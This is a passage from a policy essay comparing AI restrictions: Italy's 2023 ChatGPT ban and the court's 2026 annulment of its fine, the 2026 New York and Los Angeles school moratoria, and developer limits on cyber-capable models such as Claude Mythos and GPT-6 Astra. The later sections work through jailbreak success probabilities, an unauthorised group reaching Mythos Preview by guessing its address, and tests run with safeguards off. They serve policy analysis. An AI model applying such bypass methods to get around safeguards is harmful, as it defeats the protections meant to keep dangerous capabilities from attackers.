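| Plan proper age verification | 31 May, in use from 30 September | Sent a list of options, then chose an outside company |

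ChatGPT returned on 28 April, although two of OpenAI's measures fell short of what the Garante had ordered. A 15-year-old could still use it by claiming to have a parent's permission, and OpenAI had no reliable way to correct what the chatbot said about someone. The Garante seems to have preferred a partial result to a longer ban.

The conference paper *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* argues from the Italian case that regulators failed to account for how generative AI works. The condition on correcting false statements partly supports this. A company can correct a person's entry in a database, but a language model has no such entry, because it generates each statement from patterns spread across its parameters. But the Garante anticipated this difficulty and accepted erasure as an alternative.

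### The fine and its annulment

The Garante kept investigating after the reopening. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had explained poorly how it used data, had no age checks, and had not run the campaign the Garante ordered in 2023.

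Some of the original complaints did not lead to a penalty. The Garante dropped the charge about children's consent and did not fine OpenAI for false statements about people. It also left the Irish regulator to decide the biggest question behind the ban, whether OpenAI could rely on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh people's rights.

The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court disagreed because the Garante had not yet made a final decision when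 Ireland took over.

OpenAI currently owes no fine, and lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) presumes that the Irish regulator will take up the case. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, doubts that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If it has none, perhaps no regulator can punish that conduct. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal, though there may have been one.

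The court did not overturn the 2023 ban, and it noted that the GDPR still lets a national regulator take provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people's rights. A regulator outside Ireland may therefore find it easier to suspend a service such as ChatGPT briefly than to fine its developer.

### Whether the changes needed a ban

OpenAI said some of its changes were not a response to Italy's ban. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the company introduced new data controls in late April 2023, and that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Reuters they came from a months-long effort and not from the ban. OpenAI also told the Garante that it had created a form for opting out of training in February 2023. Both statements come from the company, which had an interest in appearing to act voluntarily, but a form that existed before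 the ban can't have resulted from it.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with concrete changes and argues that regulators' wider pressure led OpenAI to establish a European presence. It says none of this would have happened voluntarily. That claim is too strong, at least for the European presence, because OpenAI told the Court of Rome that it had set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

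The evidence that the ban caused a change is stronger for the age gate and the new privacy notice. ChatGPT had been open to the public for four months without an age check. According to the Garante, its privacy policy was available only in English, was hard to find, and did not cover the use of people's data to train the model. OpenAI fixed these problems within 17 days of receiving the conditions. Without the ban, it probably would not have done so that spring, though it might have later, as other regulators raised the same concerns.

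We can't test this by comparing Italy with its neighbours, because OpenAI applied many of the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. French and Spanish users got those changes without losing ChatGPT for four weeks.

OpenAI's conduct after the reopening is more informative, because the Garante no longer had a blocked service to bargain with. For the information campaign, the company arranged an interview with Murati in *La Repubblica*, bought space in two newspapers and proposed a video. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not first agreed on the content with it, and in June said the company's further plans were below expectations. They never resolved the dispute, which became one of the grounds for the fine.

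OpenAI did better on age verification. It sent the Garante five options on 31 May, the day they were due, and said on 29 September that it had chosen the company Yoti. One of Yoti's methods estimates a user's age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years, which is large when the aim is to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old. So OpenAI kept cooperating after it had its Italian users back, but it was less careful to do what the Garante had asked.

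The Garante could have ordered the same changes without a ban and threatened a fine if OpenAI refused, but that would have been a much weaker threat. The fine over the campaign came about 18 months after the deadline, and the court then annulled it. Under a ban, the company loses users from the first day, whatever a court decides three years later.

### What other regulators got without a ban

Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also looked into ChatGPT in 2023, and the EU's data protection authorities set up a joint task force, whose May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, only Italy's regulator had published a final decision about the chatbot's launch by March 2026. The other investigations may still have put pressure on OpenAI, but it is hard to identify a change they produced on their own.

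The Irish regulator won greater concessions from companies. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and more technical protection for personal data. In August 2024 the regulator asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

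Both interventions targeted training, so nobody in Europe lost access to a chatbot. When the complaint is about training data, this approach looks better than the Italian ban. It would not have solved all of the Garante's problems in 2023, because OpenAI had already trained the model and children were already using it. The Irish regulator also had an easier task, since it was the lead authority for both companies.

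A ban can also fail as leverage. The Garante's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026 because the developer had not engaged with the GDPR's requirements. By contrast, OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could meet most of the conditions within weeks. The blocks on Grok in January 2026 ended with promises similar to OpenAI's. A regulator that hopes to bargain should first ask whether the developer cares about the market, because if it doesn't, a temporary ban may become permanent.

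The Italian ban probably brought several useful changes forward by months, but it left everyone in the country without ChatGPT for four weeks. It did not settle whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

### After the school blocks of 2023

Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, justified the 2023 reversal by arguing that students would live and work in a world where understanding generative AI is crucial. His staff had talked to technology companies and to teachers already using the tools. He described a middle school in Queens where students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were accurate. None of this was evidence that students learned more with the chatbot, though the city had imposed the block on about as little evidence.

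Banks promised teachers a toolkit, examples of good practice and a repository where schools could share what they learned. But nearly three years later, the city was still working on basic rules for classroom use. Mills Rodrigo reports that its draft guidelines of March 2026 used a traffic-light system to sort uses of AI by risk and put almost all student use in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. After an intense backlash, the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". The district delayed the guidelines and paused software purchases over the summer.

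Los Angeles replaced its block with conditional access. Before September 2026, students aged 13 or over could use approved generative AI tools after completing lessons in digital citizenship and reviewing the district's responsible use policy, a spokesperson told the education news site K-12 Dive. This seems to contradict Mills Rodrigo's statement that the district had no specific rules on AI, though the rules may have been part of a broader technology policy.

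### The moratoria of September 2026

Both districts announced one-year moratoria on 2 September 2026. New York's covers nearly 600,000 children from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, about two thirds of the city's public school students. It applies to all software with generative AI that students use directly, according to the city's announcement, which Hetzscholdt (2026) reproduces in *Mayor Zohran Kwame Mamdani and Schools Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels today announced*. Schools can still use assistive technology for students with disabilities and English learners, and there are exceptions for coding and robotics, as Gould (2026) reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*.

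The figure of 600,000 understates the policy's reach. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reports that most high school classrooms can't use AI either. The exceptions are pilot programmes, AI literacy lessons and career courses. The city capped its five pilots at 50,000 high school students in general education classes, roughly one in six of the students above eighth grade.

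The Los Angeles moratorium covers every grade, but only on district devices and accounts. Children under 13 already had no approved access to generative AI, so officially the moratorium changes most for teenagers. In New York, by contrast, younger children face the strictest rule.

| | Blocks of 2022–23 | New York, 2026 | Los Angeles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ChatGPT | Generative AI used by students up to eighth grade, with limits in high school | Generative AI for all students on district devices |
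| Research on learning | None on ChatGPT | Several experiments and large studies | The same |
| End date | None | End of the 2026–27 school year | End of the 2026–27 school year |
| Who reports | No public body in New York; the district itself in Los Angeles | A coalition including students, parents, teachers and experts | A committee advising the school board |
| Continued use by some students | New York schools could request access | Five high school pilots | None announced |
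| Who wanted it | Officials and some schools | Organised parents, teachers and students | Organised parents and teachers |

The districts had far more research to draw on in 2026, but it doesn't clearly support what they did. The studies suggest that students learn less when AI does their homework and may learn more when it explains things under supervision. Hardly any of the research covers children below seventh grade, for whom New York's rule is strictest.

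K-12 Dive reports that campaigners want moratoria because nobody has shown that AI is safe and improves learning. Waiting for that evidence is a reasonable default for young children, since a seven-year-old probably loses little from a year's delay. The argument is less convincing for 17-year-olds, who will soon encounter these tools at work or university. Supporters of AI in schools told Gould that students learn to use it best in the classroom, where teachers can supervise. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher, worries more about teenagers, because some of them use chatbots as a kind of therapist. Blocking chatbots on school laptops does little about that, since teenagers are more likely to confide in them on a phone at home.

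Public pressure will also affect how the moratoria end. In 2023 New York's schools chancellor could change the policy by publishing an essay. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) credits organised parents with forcing the current policy, and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any rollback. *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has already rejected the idea that AI-powered early education is necessary. It would be awkward for him to change his mind if the evidence favoured using AI there.

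Other districts may follow. Sequeira reports that about half the candidates in Chicago's November 2026 school board election signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium on generative AI in classrooms. Sequeira also reports that smaller districts in five other states, including Texas and Minnesota, already block or restrict chatbots. But most American districts have avoided outright bans.

### From banning a tool to banning a function

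In 2023, New York blocked one product by its web address. The 2026 rule covers any generative AI that students use directly, in whatever software it appears. This fits the way companies now build AI into ordinary software but is much harder to carry out. Officials have to check every program for a chatbot, and Gould reports that the city is pulling dozens of them. The city also banned companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade.

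The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and was part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reported the political deal on amending the Act in May.

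The national blocks on Grok dealt with a similar problem but also cut off people who only wanted a text chatbot. Banning only the function that undresses people in images mostly avoids this, because the developer of a general image generator can disable that function and leave the rest of the tool available.

The EU's ban also doesn't need an end date, because fake nudes clearly harm the people in them, whereas the effect of a chatbot on a ten-year-old's reading is still an open question. A permanent ban on a function makes sense when the harm is clear and the function has little legitimate use, while a pause makes sense when people expect to learn something that could change the decision. Function bans are hard to enforce because regulators have to test what products can do instead of checking a list of addresses, and people can still run open-weight image models on their own computers.

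### When a pause is worth its cost

A district can study AI without banning it, as Chicago did in 2023. A pause therefore has to be better than a review during which students keep their access:

**advantage of a pause = harm prevented − useful work lost + (change in the chance of a better decision × value of that decision)**

In an invented example, a one-year pause prevents harm worth 0.01 SD of learning per student, but also prevents useful work worth 0.02 SD. A better long-term policy would be worth 0.15 SD. If the pause raises the chance of reaching that policy by 10 percentage points, its net effect is 0.01 − 0.02 + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.005 SD. If it lowers the chance by 10 points, because nobody can observe students using AI any more, the net effect is −0.025 SD.

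A pause that prevents a lot of harm is worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it. Otherwise, its value depends on the last term, which implies four conditions for using the time well.

The organisation has to state a question whose answer could change the decision. A school district could ask whether seventh-graders who use an AI maths tutor in class score higher on a test taken without it, especially if officials say in advance what result would lead them to lift the ban. "Is AI good for children?" is too vague. Someone also has to be responsible for answering the question, with enough staff and data to do so. A deadline limits the harm the ban can do and makes it harder for officials to put off the decision. Some students have to keep using the tool, or the district can't learn how it affects them.

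Italy met the first three conditions. The Garante wanted to know whether OpenAI would change specific practices, was responsible for checking, and set dates. It didn't need a test group because its question was about the company's conduct, not ChatGPT's effects on people. Samsung used its much longer ban partly to arrange tools it considered safe, and ran a pilot before opening them to a whole division.

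The school blocks of 2023 did much worse. Los Angeles promised an assessment of risks and benefits but set no deadline, and New York set neither a question to answer nor a deadline. New York could have used its exemptions as a test by comparing the schools that asked for access with similar ones that didn't.

The 2026 moratoria are better planned. Both have an end date and a group that will make recommendations, but neither district has stated a question precise enough for a study to answer. Los Angeles has announced no pilots, so its committee will have to rely on research from elsewhere. New York's pilots are all in high schools. They may show whether those students benefit from AI in class, but not whether the city should lift its full moratorium, which covers younger children.

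The pilots also need enough schools. In a trial that splits schools at random into two equal groups, the smallest effect that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

**2.8 × √[4(b + w/n) / J]**

where J is the number of schools, n is the number of students tested in each, and b and w measure how much scores vary between schools and within them, after adjusting for earlier results. With the plausible but invented values b = 0.03, w = 0.42 and n = 100, a trial in 60 schools could detect an effect of 0.13 SD. A trial in 10 schools could detect only effects above 0.33 SD, which is larger than most of those in the experiments on AI and learning. New York's cap of 50,000 students leaves room for a good trial, but perhaps not if the city splits them among five different pilots or lets enthusiastic schools volunteer.

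One school year may also be too short, as it was for Florida's phone ban. Los Angeles wants its committee's recommendations by the end of the year, and results from spring tests often arrive after that. A district could give its own shorter tests during the year, or extend only the trial and let the rest of the ban lapse.

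## Restricting dangerous capabilities at the developer

A school that blocks a chatbot is trying to reduce its students' average use. Average use matters much less when the worry is that a model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, because a single success could do enormous harm. Almost no users intend to do either, so the restriction has to stop a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

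Developers are in the best position to restrict dangerous capabilities, because only a few companies make the most capable models and they mostly run them on their own servers. A developer's restriction doesn't cover rival or open-weight models, which tend to catch up. It also affects defenders, who need much the same abilities as attackers. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser can help the browser's maker fix it or help a criminal steal passwords.

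### The arithmetic of a single success

Suppose that *n* people try to misuse a model and each of them succeeds with chance *q*. All of them fail with chance (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If each of 20 people has an independent probability q = 0.1 of getting past the restriction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. A filter that prevented 90% of chatbot use would satisfy a school, but a restriction that stops each of 20 would-be attackers 90% of the time will probably let at least one through. If q = 0.01, the chance falls to 18%. To bring it below 5%, q would have to be about 0.0026, or one success in 390 attempts.

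The number of attackers matters as much as the quality of the restriction. With 200 attackers and q = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is back up to 87%. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who would use AI to cause mass harm if they could, so it is hard to say how low q needs to be.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that knowing whether one person succeeded doesn't help predict whether anyone else will. This is unrealistic because people share jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. If all 20 people rely on the same jailbreak and it has a 10% chance of working, there is a 10% chance that all 20 get through and a 90% chance that none do.

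A leak breaks the assumption more dangerously, because it raises everyone's chance at once. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that someone publishes a stolen login, and at least one attacker is then certain to succeed. If q is otherwise 0.01, the overall chance is 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.182) = 35%, nearly double the 18% without a leak. Even if restrictions stopped every attack that didn't use the stolen login, the overall chance would still be 20%, so this developer should work on preventing the leak.

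Access to the model is also only one step towards harm. An attacker still has to get hold of materials or find a target, do the work, and avoid the police. Suppose 5% of people with access would manage all of this. Without any restriction, the chance that at least one of 20 people succeeds is 64%. If each person has only a 10% chance of getting past a restriction, their chance of success falls to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the overall chance falls to about 10%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since the determined people who get past a restriction are likely to be better than average at the remaining steps. Some could also have managed without AI.

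The chance of at least one successful attack is the right measure for biological weapons, because one engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. It is less useful for most cyberattacks, because criminals already carry out many every year and most do limited damage. A restriction that halved the number of cyberattacks would be very valuable, even though some would certainly still succeed.

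### What a model can do with its safeguards off

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published some of the best evidence on the capabilities these restrictions withhold. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no weaknesses planted for a model to find.

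Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke into the test network in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12.

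In April, AISI reported that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete an attack on a much easier network from start to finish, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The Zero Energy test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges but none of those in the most difficult category. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard challenges.

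AISI also ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer couldn't simply repeat it. The result shows what someone might be able to do if they completely defeated the safeguards. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if it can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it launched the model in November 2026, so it now relies on safeguards to prevent misuse of a capability it considers critical.

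### Forms of restriction

Developers and governments have several ways to restrict such a model, and they often combine them.

| Form | Who can use the capability | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's staff | The largest version of GPT-2 at first, in 2019 | Outside defenders get no help |
| Staged release | More people, or stronger versions, over time | GPT-2 during 2019 | Early stages may reveal little about later ones |
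| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Claude Mythos Preview | Approved users can leak access |
| General release with safeguards | Everyone, except in named fields | Claude Fable 5.2 | Jailbreaks, and refusals of legitimate requests |
| Government approval | Nobody until a regulator agrees | The proposed MONITOR Act | Delay, and misuse of the power to refuse |

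Staged release goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing news articles. The company published a small version but withheld the largest because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

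That was weak evidence that the full model was safe, because the public had been using less capable versions. Staging by user has a similar problem. If a developer starts with a few carefully chosen security companies and none of them attacks anyone, it learns very little about what the general public would do. It can still learn how capable the model is when experts use it, which is a good reason to start with them.

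OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back after publishing it, since anyone could download the model. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argued for an option between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a controlled interface. It can then limit what they do, and they can't remove the limits by modifying the model. Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra both work this way. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can close that person's account and try to block the method for everyone else.

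### Time to patch: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations use the model to look for flaws in their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model only to approved organisations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority.

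The main argument for this arrangement is that it gives software makers time to patch. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction for that reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He wrote that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a head start for a few well-chosen organisations can protect many people who never use the model.

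But a flaw remains until the software maker writes and tests a fix and users install it. If the partners fix 60% of the flaws during their head start and half of all users have installed the updates by the end of it, only 30% of the exposure is gone. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from the published fix, so people who are slow to update may be worse off for a while.

In late April, Fortune (2026) raised a related concern, that AI now finds and exploits flaws so quickly that it may leave defenders exposed. This is a reason to help slow organisations patch faster, and perhaps to lengthen the head start. It doesn't justify releasing the model to everyone at once, because those organisations would then have no head start.

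The argument that a restriction gives defenders time to patch is much weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a few days, but developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment takes months or years. A short head start would achieve little, so a developer worried about biological weapons has more reason to keep its restriction in place indefinitely.

### How outsiders got into Mythos

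The restriction on Mythos Preview failed on the day the model was announced, when a small group that shares information about unreleased AI models on a private Discord channel gained access, according to The Next Web. The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group had information from an earlier leak at the AI training company Mercor.

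The group was still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported the story, but had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. As far as anyone has reported, the breach did no damage. That was because of who gained access, since attackers could presumably have come in the same way.

The one-success formula also applies to the organisations a developer gives access to, because each has staff and contractors who could leak it. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, an invented figure, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with 10 organisations and 80% with 160. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The expansion helped more defenders but probably made another leak more likely.

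A developer that wants to admit this many organisations has to assume that some outsiders will get in, and it has to watch for them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company now keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. This could reduce what someone with a stolen account does before Anthropic notices, though it wouldn't stop them from logging in.

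### Two versions of the same model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic had originally thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 came with new safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, which *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes as identical to Fable 5 apart from Fable's limits.

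Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, also share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, while security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on two other Claude models.

Restricting dangerous capabilities at the developer takes far less away from most users than an access ban does. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But these scores are averages, and people who work in the restricted fields are affected more, so a virologist may run into refusals every day even if a physicist never sees one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives, which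 suggests that the original version blocked a lot of legitimate work.

OpenAI also sets its limits by user. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI decided to limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because of hacking concerns, after the model found and used two previously unknown flaws in an internal test. The company has a separate version, GPT-6 Cyber, for vetted security work. OpenAI says that accounts it considers higher-risk get refusals on a broader range of cyber requests than ordinary accounts do.

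The same page reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who keeps trying may still get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a user who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. If OpenAI closed the account after three attempts, that chance would fall to 23%. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, and one answer is far from enough for a successful attack, but the example shows why monitoring accounts can matter as much as training the model to refuse.

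Unlike a school filter, Fable and Astra therefore depend on safeguards that can detect a dangerous request, even when someone disguises it or splits it into harmless-looking parts, and on the developer's ability to recognise a dangerous user. OpenAI says it tests Astra against the jailbreaks that people found in earlier rounds of testing. That protects against known tricks, but unknown ones are the main worry because an attacker needs only one success.

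### Government approval before release

The US government took a much blunter approach to Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after its release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). DW reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

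A restriction on one group thus became an access ban for all users, including American security teams that were using Mythos 5 for defence. The government first let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

As in Italy, the block put pressure on the developer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That standard is far vaguer than the nine conditions the Italian regulator published. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports.

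Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would create a licensing system in which developers need government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations, but independent organisations, rather than the government, would verify the models.

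Two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. A model that can break into a hardened network is a risk even before release, because staff could misuse it or outsiders could steal it.

A requirement for approval and a power to block releases differ mainly in what happens when the regulator is slow. If developers need approval, the model stays off the market and defenders go without it. If the regulator has to act to block a release, a dangerous model gets out. Requiring approval is safer for a capability that could cause a pandemic. The case is weaker for a small improvement to a model already on sale, so a licensing system needs a sensible definition of which models are advanced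 enough to need a license.

Approval also depends on tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to challenge models for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI needed only a few days, from 10 to 13 November, to run the test on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. So a regulator could decide within weeks if the tests were ready in advance, but it would have to keep building harder ones.

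Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company has an interest in limiting the government's discretion, but a developer can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and neither can customers who may lose the model overnight.

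### Defenders left out and errors in vetting

A hospital that isn't on a developer's list has to defend itself without the best tools, while its attackers may eventually get them anyway. The hospital still benefits when Microsoft or a browser maker fixes its software, but a software update doesn't correct weak passwords or badly chosen settings on the hospital's own network. Someone has to test that network specifically. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations needed to reassess their resilience now. Many of them have no access to a model like the one that broke in.

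The developer could help a hospital without giving it the model, by letting an approved security company test the hospital's network. But this gives more power to the companies that have access. Anthropic's first partners included some of the largest technology companies in the world. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. It therefore has a conflict of interest, even if it treats every application fairly, because it decides whether potential competitors can use the model behind its own product.

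Giving the decision to a government would remove this conflict, but the June order shows that officials can also use such power abruptly. Whoever decides, it would be better to publish the criteria, set a deadline for decisions and let rejected applicants appeal to someone independent. The standards Anthropic wants for government decisions would also suit its own verification programmes.

Clear rules would not prevent mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access to a restricted model and 20 of them are planning an attack. Checks that catch 95% of the attackers and wrongly reject 10% of the others would turn away about 1,000 honest applicants and still leave a 64% chance of admitting at least one attacker. If stricter checks caught 99% of the attackers and wrongly rejected 30% of the others, that chance would fall to 18%, but about 3,000 honest applicants would be turned away.

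The stricter checks are clearly better if one attacker could start a pandemic and the honest applicants would mostly lose some convenience. The choice is harder in cybersecurity, because 2,000 more defenders could prevent many attacks, and an attacker who gets access may do no more damage than criminals already do. A developer that uses the same threshold for both fields will probably be too lax in biology or too strict in cybersecurity.

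## How long a restriction holds

A restriction on a dangerous capability holds until someone outside the developer's reach has the same capability. Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from training its own model to find and exploit software flaws and publishing it less than five months later. The value of a restriction therefore depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do in the meantime.

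In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner described an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. This period begins when it becomes clear what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available.

### Why capabilities spread

The buffer ends because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as

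**p = fₜ(i)**

where *i* is what a developer spends on computing power for training, and *f* describes how well that money turns into performance at time *t*. Better chips and algorithms keep improving *f*. Training a program to label 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer gets more performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

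A simplified version of the model shows how long others have to wait. If the cost of reaching some level is C today and halves every *h* months, a developer with a budget of B can afford it after

**h × log₂(C / B)**

months. Suppose that the level costs $1 billion and the cost halves every eight months. A developer with $250 million waits 16 months, by which time the first developer's billion buys what would have cost $4 billion at the start. Someone with $100,000 waits almost nine years.

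The person with $100,000 may not have to wait that long, because one well-funded developer may publish its model's weights, or trained parameters, and running a model is far cheaper than training it. An August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year. The most useful measure of the buffer is therefore how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models.

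### One lag, two defences

Suppose a restricted model learns to break into the control systems of water companies, and an open-weight model matches it eight months later. If the companies start at once, they can change weak passwords and disconnect equipment from the internet in six months, with two months to spare. Replacing old equipment that nobody can update takes twelve months, so companies that depend on it are exposed for four months.

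More generally,

**time to spare = warning + lag − delay − time needed**

where the warning is how far ahead someone forecasts the capability, and the delay is how long defenders then take to start. A three-month delay turns the six-month defence from two months early to one month late. Four months' warning would be just enough for the twelve-month defence.

Toner recommends lengthening the buffer by slowing the spread of a capability and by forecasting it earlier, as the formula suggests. Neither helps much when the defence takes years. If a country needs three years to build enough vaccine factories, extending the lag from eight months to twelve cuts the exposed period only from 28 months to 24.

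### The measured lag

Estimates for 2026 of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from about two months to eight. The newest, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), uses an index of general ability, as does the estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields. Two other estimates cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British institute that tested the Astra models, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI.

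| Estimate | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
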